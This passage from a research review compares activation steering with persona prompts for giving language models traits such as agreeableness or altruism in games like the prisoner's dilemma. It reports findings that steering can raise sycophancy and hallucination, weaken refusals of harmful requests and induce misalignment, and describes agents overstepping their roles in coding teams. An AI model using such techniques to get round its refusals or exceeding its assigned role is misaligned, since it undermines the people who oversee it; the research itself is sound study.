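It is unclear how much of the gap would remain for personality traits. Most of AxBench's concepts are narrow topics that the model has to work into an unrelated answer, while an altruistic player never has to mention altruism. For Big Five traits, Feng and colleagues' steered model scored higher than a model prompted with a single adjective. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found that vectors increased hallucination and sycophancy more than prompts did. Safety training may explain this, since it teaches models to resist instructions to misbehave. But steering didn't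 work for every undesirable trait in that study, and in Llama it weakened a psychopathic trait instead of strengthening it.

The few studies that use both methods on strategic or antisocial choices give mixed results. A Machiavellian prompt raised Llama's scenario scores far more than steering did, but in bargaining over second-hand goods, the effects of prompting and steering on price were statistically indistinguishable. None of these studies matched the two methods for strength. A fairer test would set the steering coefficient to shift average giving as much as the prompt does, then compare how much the results vary and what else changes.

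### Right on average, wrong on some inputs

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on many individual inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that in many datasets, steering shifted the model's behaviour in the wrong direction for almost half of the inputs. For some behaviours, steering had no useful effect on the typical input.

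An average shift in the right direction can hide many inputs that move in the wrong one. If 55% of inputs move 2 units in the right direction and 45% move 1 unit in the wrong direction, the average is still 0.65 units in the right direction. These reversals matter more for games than for general conversation because an agent that bargains all day sees thousands of nearly identical prompts. If steering has the wrong effect on that kind of prompt, the agent will get most of its decisions wrong.

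Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested one likely cause of unreliable steering. They found that a mean-difference vector works better when the individual differences it averages point in similar directions. Suppose activations had only two numbers. The differences (3, 2) and (3, −2) average to (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with each of them (1 would mean the same direction). The differences (1, 4) and (1, −4) average to (1, 0), which has a similarity of only 0.24 with each, so the average is a poor summary of them.

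This gives researchers a quick check to run before any game. If a trait's example differences point in different directions, its vector will probably steer badly. A forgiveness vector might well fail this check, because forgiving a betrayal is different from trusting the same person with money again. Sun and Zhang don't report the check for their forgiveness vector, which made choices less forgiving in three games.

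The answer format can also produce reversals. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work found much of the variation in steering's effect between inputs depended on which answer token stood for the behaviour. Chojnacki's prisoner's dilemma had the same problem with "green" and "blue".

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) grouped the prompts on which steering failed by their activations. In the most common group, with 30% to 90% of failures, the activation already pointed away from the steering direction. The paper attributes these failures to the model not representing the concept for those prompts. Alternatively, those activations may have had further to move and needed stronger steering.

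Researchers have checked steering input by input, but none of the studies discussed here does the same for persona prompts. Steering therefore looks less reliable partly because researchers have examined it more closely.

### Strength, repetition and wording

The evidence for a graded dose-response is much stronger for steering than for persona prompts. Giving in Zhang and colleagues' dictator game changed smoothly with steering strength, as did cooperation under Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's clamping. However, the effect of Sun and Zhang's altruism vector reversed at strong negative settings. Persona prompts could also vary by degree, but Sakai and colleagues tested only three unevenly spaced levels of each trait. Their results don't show whether play at an agreeableness of 3 is halfway between play at 1 and 5, or whether it switches suddenly.

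Variation between runs is harder to compare. A single session is very weak evidence, as Chojnacki's Mixtral games showed. If cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 30 points between games, the difference between two single games has a standard deviation of 42 points. With 100 games per condition, as in Sakai and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages is about 4 points. Leon and colleagues ran only one session for each combination of character, model and temperature, so they can't separate the persona's effect from chance.

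Low variation across trials also doesn't guarantee reliability. Sun and Zhang found that at large steering coefficients, responses became more alike, but the reasoning stated in them stopped matching the final choices.

Wording can vary in both the text that specifies the personality and the text that describes the game. For steering, the personality text is the set of examples used to build the vector. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but all seven types had the intended effect on average, and none was clearly best. However, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could not reproduce their cooperation direction with new sets of prompts. For persona prompts, Han and colleagues tried three styles, and all of them changed self-reports strongly.

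Lekeas and Stamatopoulos showed, using neutral labels, that the description of the game has a large effect on play even without a persona. No study discussed here repeats a trait-steering or persona-prompt experiment with the options renamed. Doing so is probably the most useful missing test for both methods.

### Hostile opponents and new games

Steering and persona prompts can both keep a model cooperative for ten rounds if the opponent cooperates too. Mistral-Nemo, steered toward agreeableness, had a median defection rate of zero against a constant cooperator. GPT-5, given its own trait scores in the prompt, cooperated almost 100% of the time with constant cooperators, tit for tat and grim trigger. It gave up the last-round defection that had earned it 2 extra points.

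Against a constant defector, a trait that persists reliably can hurt the agent's owner. Steering by Ong and colleagues raised the exploitability rate from 0 to 0.44, so the trait persisted to some extent under bad treatment, to the model's detriment. The effect of prompting depended on the model generation. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o their own trait scores made them cooperate considerably more and lowered their payoffs, while GPT-5 barely changed. If we treat the reported tests as ordinary t-tests on 100 games per condition, cooperation rose by about 1.8, 4.5 and 0.4 standard deviations, respectively.

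Prompts may appear to lead to more sensible play than vectors only because the models differed. The steered model had 12 billion parameters, while the most selective prompted model was GPT-5. A more capable model might still recognise a hopeless opponent with a fixed vector added.

Neither study reports cooperation round by round, so the effects could have faded as defections accumulated. Han and colleagues cite evidence that the effects of persona prompts often weaken over long interactions. The program adds a steering vector again at every token, so the vector never ends up far back in the conversation, but the growing record of the game could still outweigh it.

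There is some evidence that both methods transfer to new games. The altruism vectors carried over from moral dilemmas to sharing money, and from the dictator game to the trust and public goods games, but the forgiveness vector's effect on choices varied from game to game. Sun and Zhang's altruistic instructions raised altruism ratings in all six of their games, but the ratings were based on what the model wrote, not what it chose.

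In the table, "not tested" means that none of the studies discussed here reports a test.

| Test | Trait steering | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Intended direction | Mostly for agreeableness and altruism, mixed for forgiveness | Strong for agreeableness, weak in some small models |
| Dose-response | Smooth over a limited range | Only three levels tested |
| Similar results across runs | Little evidence in games | Identical play at agreeableness 1 |
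| Renamed options | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ten rounds, cooperative opponent | Lasts | Lasts |
| Ten rounds, constant defector | 44% cooperation in one model | Large increase in two models, small in GPT-5 |
| New games | Altruism transfers, forgiveness varies | Ratings transfer, choices less clear |

### Two ways to shift the same odds

Prompts and steering vectors may act on the same quantity inside the model. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) treat a model's behaviour as if it reflected a degree of belief that a certain persona applies. This mathematical description doesn't require the model to believe anything in the human sense.

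By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better the evidence fits the hypothesis than its alternative. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Bigelow and colleagues propose that text in the prompt supplies evidence, while steering changes the odds beforehand. With $p$ as the probability of answering like the persona, $N$ as the number of examples in the prompt and $m$ as the steering coefficient,

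$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{k}$$

where $b$ is the model's starting tendency, $a$ and $\gamma$ measure how strongly it responds to steering and examples, and $k$ is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with statements expressing psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of nihilism. They asked the model whether it would say each statement. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted the persona, and the researchers added a mean-difference vector at various strengths. Half of the statements needed a "Yes" to match the persona and half a "No", so a vector that merely favoured one word would not have increased the overall match with the persona. The formula's predictions of the average probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of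 .98 with the actual values.

Because the two effects add in log-odds, combining them can change behaviour by a surprising amount. Suppose $b = -4$, $a = \gamma = 1$ and $k = 0.5$. These numbers are invented, but they produce the right qualitative pattern.

| Probability of matching the persona | No examples | 4 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| $m = 2$ | 12% | 50% | 88% |

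Four examples and the vector each add 10 percentage points on their own, but together they add 48. However, if a prompt already produces the behaviour 98% of the time, the same vector can add less than 2 points. Llama's giving in the dictator game, which started close to an even split, may be an example of this smaller effect.

The formula also predicts that the persona becomes more likely than not once $\gamma N^k$ exceeds $-(b + am)$. In the invented example, this tipping point is 16 examples without steering, 4 with $m = 2$ and 36 with $m = -2$. Predicted and observed tipping points correlated at .97. So steering against a dark trait should raise the amount of bad context needed to bring it out, but enough context could still overcome the vector. Near the tipping point, a small change in the coefficient can flip most of the model's choices, which weakens the claim that steering offers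 fine control.

In a repeated game, the record of the model's own past moves resembles the examples in these prompts. If steering makes a model cooperate in the first few rounds, that record may encourage more cooperation even after the steering stops. Researchers could test this by switching the vector off after round three.

But Bigelow and colleagues prompted models with lists of example answers, not persona instructions like "you are generous". An instruction might act as one strong piece of evidence, but they didn't test this or use any games. The effect of steering also broke down at large coefficients, and there was no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

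The formula is also in tension with the reversals described above. It implies that a vector shifts the log-odds of every input by the same amount, $am$, so no input should move the wrong way. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages, which could follow the formula closely even if many individual answers don't.

### What each method offers

The strongest practical argument for steering is that the prompt doesn't have to describe the personality. If the prompt contains no persona instructions, the agent can't accidentally reveal them to a negotiating partner, weigh them against the rules of the game, or treat them as irrelevant. The steering coefficient can also be set to any value, whereas nobody knows how much more generous "very generous" makes an agent than "generous" does.

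A trait direction can also measure a trait. The mean difference scored highest in AxBench's detection test, so an operator could project an agent's activations onto a trait direction to detect drift, even if no one is steering the agent. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that trait scores from activations varied less than questionnaire scores when the researchers reworded the questions or the role-play instructions. But a direction that measures a trait well may still be poor for steering. In AxBench, the linear probe detected concepts almost as well as the mean difference but was nearly useless for steering, and *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) describes the same pattern in Frising and Balcells' Big Five directions.

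Prompts are much easier to use. Sakai and colleagues could test GPT-5 through OpenAI's ordinary interface. Steering requires access to the model's activations, which in practice means using an open model or getting the developer's help. Prompts also tend to damage the text less. In AxBench, every increase in steering strength made the model worse at following its instructions.

Prompts can also express a conditional strategy, such as "Cooperate until the other player defects twice, then stop," which a fixed vector for agreeableness cannot. For an agent that will meet both fair and unfair opponents, the condition may matter more than the average level of cooperation. The two methods could be combined, with a prompt for the strategy and a small steering coefficient for tone or generosity, though nobody seems to have tried this in a game.

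### Long reasoning before a move

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and it is unclear whether either method still works when they do. None of the studies discussed here steers a trait in such a model while it plays a game. Han and colleagues left reasoning models out, and Sakai and colleagues ran GPT-5's games at its lowest reasoning setting. Sakai and colleagues did vary the setting for the questionnaire and found that it barely affected the average scores, but stable questionnaire scores are weak evidence that the model's play would also be stable.

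Evidence from shorter reasoning is mildly encouraging. Ong and colleagues' model reasoned step by step before each move, and the agreeableness vector still had a large effect. Outside games, Courtis and Hu steered Big Five traits in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. But gpt-oss-20b, which also reasons before it answers, was much harder to steer than Qwen3-8B.

Long reasoning could strengthen a vector's effect or cancel it. The vector acts on every token, so it can bias each step of the reasoning, and each biased sentence becomes context for the next. But reasoning also lets the model work out the payoffs and find that defecting yields more. Adding the vector only during the reasoning, only during the final answer or during both would show which stage matters. If it worked only during the final answer, it would probably be making a particular word more likely rather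 than changing how the model weighs the options.

Reasoning can also change a model's baseline behavior. Llama-3-70B, for example, switched from cooperating to defecting when it reasoned. Sakai and colleagues cite similar findings that models with explicit reasoning make more self-interested choices. A steering coefficient tuned on quick answers may therefore be far too weak when the same model reasons.

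## What does steering cost in capability and coherence?

A larger steering coefficient can strengthen a weak effect, but past some point it makes the model's answers worse. The model repeats itself, goes off topic or loses track of the rules, and in a game this can look like a change of strategy. Most of the game studies measured this damage loosely or not at all, so many of the best figures come from other tasks.

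### Why strong steering breaks the text

Training fits a model's later layers to the activations that its earlier layers produce from ordinary text, but steering can create activations that no text would produce. *Why Steering Works* (2026) pictures ordinary activations as lying on or near a thin surface, or manifold, in activation space. A small push leaves an activation close to the surface, while a large one moves it to a region where the remaining layers decode it unreliably. The paper represents this with a validity factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the steering coefficient moves away from zero in either direction. This is an assumption, though a plausible one, and it would explain why Courtis and Hu got diminishing returns for all five Big Five traits at high strengths, since a stronger push toward a trait adds little if the later layers can no longer use the result.

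A large vector also weakens everything else in the activation. Llama and Qwen models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it. In the earlier example, the activation is (1, 1, 1) and the trait direction is (2, 0, −1), so a coefficient of 5 gives (11, 1, −4). Scaled back to the activation's original length, this is about (1.62, 0.15, −0.59). The second number shrinks from 1 to 0.15 even though the vector adds nothing to it. If that number recorded the opponent's last move, later layers would receive the information at 15% of its normal strength, compared with 76% for a coefficient of 0.5.

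### Coherence can collapse while exam scores hold

Sun and Zhang had GPT-4.1-mini rate the coherence of Qwen's answers under altruism steering, from 0 for invalid English to 100 for an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question. Coherence fell as the steering coefficient moved away from zero, and fell much faster as it approached −5 or 5. At those strengths, Qwen occasionally switched between English and Chinese, in addition to the mismatches between reasoning and choice mentioned earlier. Large positive coefficients also made its language grandiose.

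They therefore concentrate on coefficients from −3 to 3. The dictator-game result of $55 comes from the edge of this range, and the comparison of ratings with payments in the reparation game extends to 5. The judge was also instructed to ignore whether an answer was correct. A fluent answer that got the payoffs wrong could score 100 for coherence, so a perfect score wouldn't show that the model understood the game.

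Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest independent check in *Steering at the Source*. They used the same size of Qwen model, the same layer for most traits and the same judge, and also tested Llama-3.1-8B. Their six personas included the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating ones from Chen and colleagues' original work, along with humorous, passionate and helpless ones. Coherence fell whether they steered toward or away from an extreme persona, but it collapsed earlier and more steeply when they steered toward one.

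Chen and colleagues reported that steering with persona vectors somewhat reduced general capability. The usual test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In Izawa and colleagues' experiments, MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of the unsteered score for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths where the model's free text was already incoherent. Scores on an instruction-following test did decline, but only after coherence had. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model, didn't reliably track the loss of coherence either.

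A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a steered agent is working properly. Izawa and colleagues add the vector only to the response tokens, so the model reads the exam question unsteered, and a multiple-choice answer can be very short. This may explain why the damage didn't show up in the MMLU score. It would also fit the opposite result from Herbster and colleagues, who steered Llama-3.3-70B on all tokens and found that MMLU was the most sensitive of their three benchmarks.

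*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering typically changed scores on MMLU and a trivia test by less than 5% across six models. One model scored only 22% on MMLU without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing, so its MMLU score could not show whether steering reduced its knowledge. The study also found that steering can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests even when its general capability is intact.

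The losses were much larger where researchers measured the quality of free text directly. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, and 78.6 and 82.4 with two kinds of prompt. These averages include attempts to imitate public figures, which steering did badly, so its scores for personality alone may be higher.

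*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows that the collapse can happen quickly. It steered Qwen3.5-27B at 16 layers at once, with 313 prompts asking for harmful content.

| Coefficient | Answers with coherence above 50 | Mean coherence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | – |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4.3 |

The study counted an answer as misaligned only if it was both harmful and coherent. Just one answer qualified at a coefficient of 1 because the steering was too weak, and hardly any could qualify at 5 because the text was nonsense. Someone who saw only the final count could easily conclude that steering had no effect in either case.

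Ong and colleagues also steered 16 layers at once in their prisoner's dilemma experiments, with a coefficient of 3.5, so a coherence score for their agreeable player would be useful. That player may still have been coherent, since their vectors and model were different and its sample responses were readable.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering compared

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering as ways of giving a model a Big Five trait. Their prompt included example answers for all five traits and told the model which trait to adopt. They fine-tuned by training a small set of extra weights for each trait, and steered with a mean-difference vector. A classifier measured how much more often the model expressed the trait, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the changes for Gemma-2-2B, the only model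 on which they ran all three methods.

| Trait | Trait gain: prompt | Trait gain: fine-tuning | Trait gain: steering | MMLU: prompt | MMLU: fine-tuning | MMLU: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.64 | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.14 |
| Agreeableness | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.44 | −0.07 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Openness | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.10 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
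| Conscientiousness | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.29 | −0.07 | +0.01 | −0.43 |

Steering had the smallest effect on every trait, yet it lowered MMLU accuracy by 26 points on average, compared with 7 for each of the other methods. The result for agreeableness is the most discouraging for anyone who wants a cooperative agent, because prompting raised the trait slightly more than steering did and lowered accuracy by less than a sixth as much.

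The 45-point drop is suspiciously large, though. Guessing on a four-option exam gives 25%. If the figures are plain differences in accuracy, as the paper's definitions suggest, the unsteered model would have needed to score at least 70% for the steered model to do as well as guessing. That would be remarkable for a model with 2 billion parameters. More likely, the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. The test required step-by-step reasoning and a structured reply, and steering could have disrupted either. Handa and colleagues describe the steered text as still coherent, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

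Handa and colleagues also chose each steering strength by how well it produced the trait, without considering the loss of capability, so weaker steering might have given a much better tradeoff. Each figure comes from a single run on 350 questions. With a sample that small, chance could easily produce a 4-point difference, which is enough to explain the openness result but not the larger drops. On Llama-3-8B, prompting and fine-tuning never lowered scores by more than 4 points. Handa and colleagues didn't steer that model, so steering might also lower scores less there.

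On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, steering lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 points, while prompting raised it by 6 to 9. The test had only 53 tasks, so each of these differences amounts to about two to seven tasks.

The bias results were more erratic. Handa and colleagues used questions that don't give enough information to answer, so a confident choice between two people reflects either a stereotype or its reverse. Positive changes mean more stereotyped answers, and negative changes mean more answers against the stereotype.

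| Change in bias score, Gemma-2-2B | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −2.7 | −9.4 | +5.1 |
| Agreeableness | −0.3 | −6.0 | −29.7 |
| Neuroticism | +7.3 | −14.3 | −29.7 |
| Openness | +1.9 | +22.3 | −1.9 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.1 | −12.4 | +22.1 |

Steering toward agreeableness lowered the measured bias, but steering toward neuroticism, a very different trait, changed the score by exactly the same amount. This could happen if both vectors removed the measured bias completely, for instance because the model stopped choosing between the people. The published figures can't confirm this, but damage to the model explains the lower score at least as well as greater fairness does.

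### Changes in other traits

A vector can also work as intended and still change something else. If a trait direction $v$ makes an angle $\theta$ with the direction for another trait, then adding $\beta v$ moves the activation along that other direction by

$$\beta \lVert v \rVert \cos\theta$$

If the directions for agreeableness and another trait have a cosine similarity of 0.3, steering 10 units toward agreeableness also moves the activations 3 units toward the other trait, and doubling the coefficient doubles both.

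Handa and colleagues found that their vector for openness overlapped with conscientiousness. They kept only the clearest examples of openness and added a second vector that contrasted the two traits directly. Even then, steering raised openness by only 0.10. Courtis and Hu expected their Big Five steering to affect traits other than the intended one, but they didn't measure this. They suggest scoring all five traits after every intervention, which would take little extra work in any of the game studies.

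In *Exploitation Without Deception*, subtracting the dark-triad features raised narcissism and the willingness to endorse harm. It also raised callousness from 1.77 to 2.10 on the five-point scale, even though the model's stated concern for others stayed at the maximum. The model's self-rated ability to read emotions rose from 3.92 to 4.42. An engineer who subtracted these features to make an agent kinder would get mixed changes, some in the wrong direction.

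Steering may have side effects in games that are unrelated to personality. Zhang and colleagues' generosity vector seems to have changed choices about risk and waiting for money. An agent that shares more because it has become careless with money is a poor substitute for a generous one, and researchers can't distinguish the two with a dictator game alone.

### When a broken player looks like a kind one

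A confused model may repeat one move. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model stuck on "cooperate" never provokes anyone, always forgives and never retaliates, so it looks kind. The four rates that Ong and colleagues used can help distinguish a changed strategy from this kind of failure.

| Player | Troublemaking | Exploitability | Forgiveness | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck on "cooperate" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
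| Stuck on "defect" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random moves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steered toward agreeableness (medians) | 0 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The agreeable model doesn't match any of the three broken players. A stuck player would have cooperated with a constant defector every time, and a random one would have defected against a constant cooperator about half the time. This is modest evidence that the model was still following the game. A one-round game doesn't allow this comparison, because each condition gives only a single rate or average. The more uniform answers that Sun and Zhang got at high coefficients could also be mistaken for a firm strategy.

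Invalid answers can also be mistaken for a drop in defection. Chojnacki measures defection as the probability of the word "blue". If steering made the model always answer "Tuesday", that probability would drop to zero, and the model would appear to have stopped defecting. To guard against this, he requires that "green" and "blue" together keep nearly all of the next-token probability.

Dropping the invalid answers doesn't solve the problem, because it changes which answers are averaged. In Berg and Lulla's search for good settings, at a coefficient of 0.4, steering with three dark-triad features gave an average of 2.08 on the 12 scenarios, with valid answers to all of them. Steering with five features gave an average of 4.00, but the model answered only three of the 12 scenarios with a valid digit.

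The three valid answers add up to 12. If the nine missing answers had all been 1, the average over all 12 scenarios would have been 21/12 = 1.75, lower than with three features. If they had all been 5, the average would have been 57/12 = 4.75. So the apparent doubling of antisocial behaviour is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a near-maximum score.

The increase with five features might not reflect any change in the answers. In the main experiment, which used three features, the three highest-scoring scenarios averaged 3.87. If those were the three that still produced valid answers, dropping the rest would account for nearly the whole increase. Berg and Lulla correctly treated the five-feature run as a collapse and used three features instead. But on the Short Dark Triad questionnaire, the model still gave valid answers to 25 of 27 items with the same five features. A setting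 that works on one task can fail on another, so researchers need to count valid answers in every game they use.

### Four checks for damage

No single check can show whether steering has changed a model's strategy or damaged the model, but four checks together would nearly be enough. Existing studies have mostly run them one at a time.

| Check, with steering switched on | What it can detect | Who ran something like it |
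|---|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | Effects that any push of that size would have | Lekeas and Stamatopoulos |
| Share of legal moves | A model that has stopped playing | Chojnacki; Berg and Lulla when choosing settings |
| Questions about the payoffs | A model that plays without knowing the rules | Ma |
| Unrelated task | A general loss of ability, or a vector that changes every answer | Zhang and colleagues |

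A random vector works as a control because it pushes the activation as far as the trait vector does while containing almost nothing of the trait. In a space with 3,600 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given trait direction is typically about 1/√3600, or 0.017. If both vectors make the model cooperate more, the trait probably isn't responsible. But a random vector may be too weak a control. Izawa and colleagues' results show that coherence depends on the direction of a push as well as its strength, so a vector for an irrelevant trait, such as humour, would be a stricter control.

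Two studies include partial versions of that tougher test. Chojnacki swept 2,339 features. In the two Gemma models, the gap between adding and subtracting a feature averaged around zero, so steering didn't push the model toward one move by default. But several features produced gaps above 60 points, which makes the 47 points for "sacrifice" less impressive than it would be in isolation. The features Berg and Lulla chose by label are a similar control, which supports their result on the scenarios but undermines it on the moral dilemmas.

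Questions about payoffs are the most neglected check and probably the most useful. Before or after each move, the experimenter could ask the steered model how many years it would serve if it cooperated and the other player defected. Ma came closest to this check by discarding trials in which the model miscalculated payoffs. He discarded about the same number in each steering condition, which suggests that his interventions didn't harm the model's arithmetic. Sun and Zhang report no payoff questions, random vector or unrelated task, so coherence ratings are their only check on whether steering damaged the model.

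Zhang and colleagues' three puzzles are an unrelated task, but an easy one. A better task would require skills similar to those the game requires. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which steers models toward formal logic, found that strong steering hurt performance on factual questions far more than on logic problems. Its vectors are designed to suppress a text's content, so trait vectors may show the opposite pattern. In either case, a trivia score wouldn't show whether an agent can still compare two payoffs.

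### Steering fewer parts of the model

The simplest way to limit the damage is to change less of the model, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did by clamping their cooperation direction at one layer and one token.

Izawa and colleagues steer only a few attention heads. Each layer contains many heads, which work in parallel and bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, where it mixes with the output of other components. They measured how much each head contributes to the persona vector and found three heads in Qwen2.5-7B and three in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for all six personas. Switching off the important heads made a prompted persona much weaker without lowering coherence.

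To compare methods fairly, they calculated the average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For the humorous persona in Qwen, this was 17.8 with ordinary steering of the residual stream and 60.7 with steering of the three heads. Across all six personas, steered both toward and away from the trait, steering the heads worked best in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

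The exceptions were attempts to make Llama more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, so the method may be less helpful for dark-triad traits. In larger models, the relevant heads were also spread over several layers. Izawa and colleagues call these "Style Modulation Heads" because they mainly affect style and leave factual content alone. A more basic worry for strategic play is therefore that steering them could make an agent's tone warmer without changing its offers. Repeating Sun and Zhang's dictator game with only these heads steered would be a quick test.

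### Steering only when it is needed

A steering vector of fixed strength pushes the model even when its behaviour is already fine. In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead vary the strength from token to token. They work with teams of agents that write software together, such as a programmer and a code reviewer. These agents often do each other's jobs. For example, the reviewer might rewrite code it should only comment on.

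For each role, they compute a vector from the difference in activations with and without the role's instructions. They also train a detector, a simple linear classifier that reads the current activation and gives the probability $p$ that the agent is overstepping its role. The steered activation is

$$h' = h + \alpha\, p\, v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, an agent that is almost certainly overstepping ($p = 0.9$) gets 90% of the vector, while one that is doing its own job ($p = 0.1$) gets 10%. Yang and colleagues compared this with constant steering and with applying the full vector only when $p$ exceeds 0.5. Quality is the average of three scores for how complete, executable and consistent with the request the software was.

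| Steering | Tasks with overstepping, Qwen | Quality, Qwen | Tasks with overstepping, Llama | Quality, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 0.755 | 25.3% | 0.685 |
| Constant | 5.9% | 0.821 | 6.8% | 0.742 |
| On/off | 9.8% | 0.822 | 10.5% | 0.751 |
| Scaled by the detector | 7.8% | 0.838 | 7.8% | 0.761 |

Constant steering was the most effective at keeping agents in their roles, but it sometimes made agents that had been behaving properly produce meaningless text. Scaling the steering strength kept them in role slightly less well but produced better software. This advantage was fairly small, since constant steering already achieved more than three-quarters of the improvement in quality. Steering of any kind raised quality overall because the right behaviour also made the team more productive, a benefit that isn't built into steering with a trait vector in a game.

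Conditional steering can still reduce a model's capabilities if ordinary text meets the condition. One of Herbster and colleagues' methods intervenes only when an activation falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. Ordinary, harmless text also fell on that side, so the method kept correcting it, and the model's MMLU score fell by 16 points. A similar rule for compassion left capabilities largely intact. Their fixed-coefficient method did more damage overall.

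Nobody seems to have tried conditional steering with a personality trait in a game. It would suit the agreeable player in the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperated in 44% of rounds against an opponent that always defected. A detector could estimate the probability $q$ that the other player is exploiting the agent, and the program could add $\alpha(1 - q)v$ instead of $\alpha v$, where $v$ is the agreeableness vector. The agent would then get almost full steering with a fair partner and almost none with a constant defector. An experiment would have to compare this with a prompt that states the same condition in words, since a prompt needs no detector.
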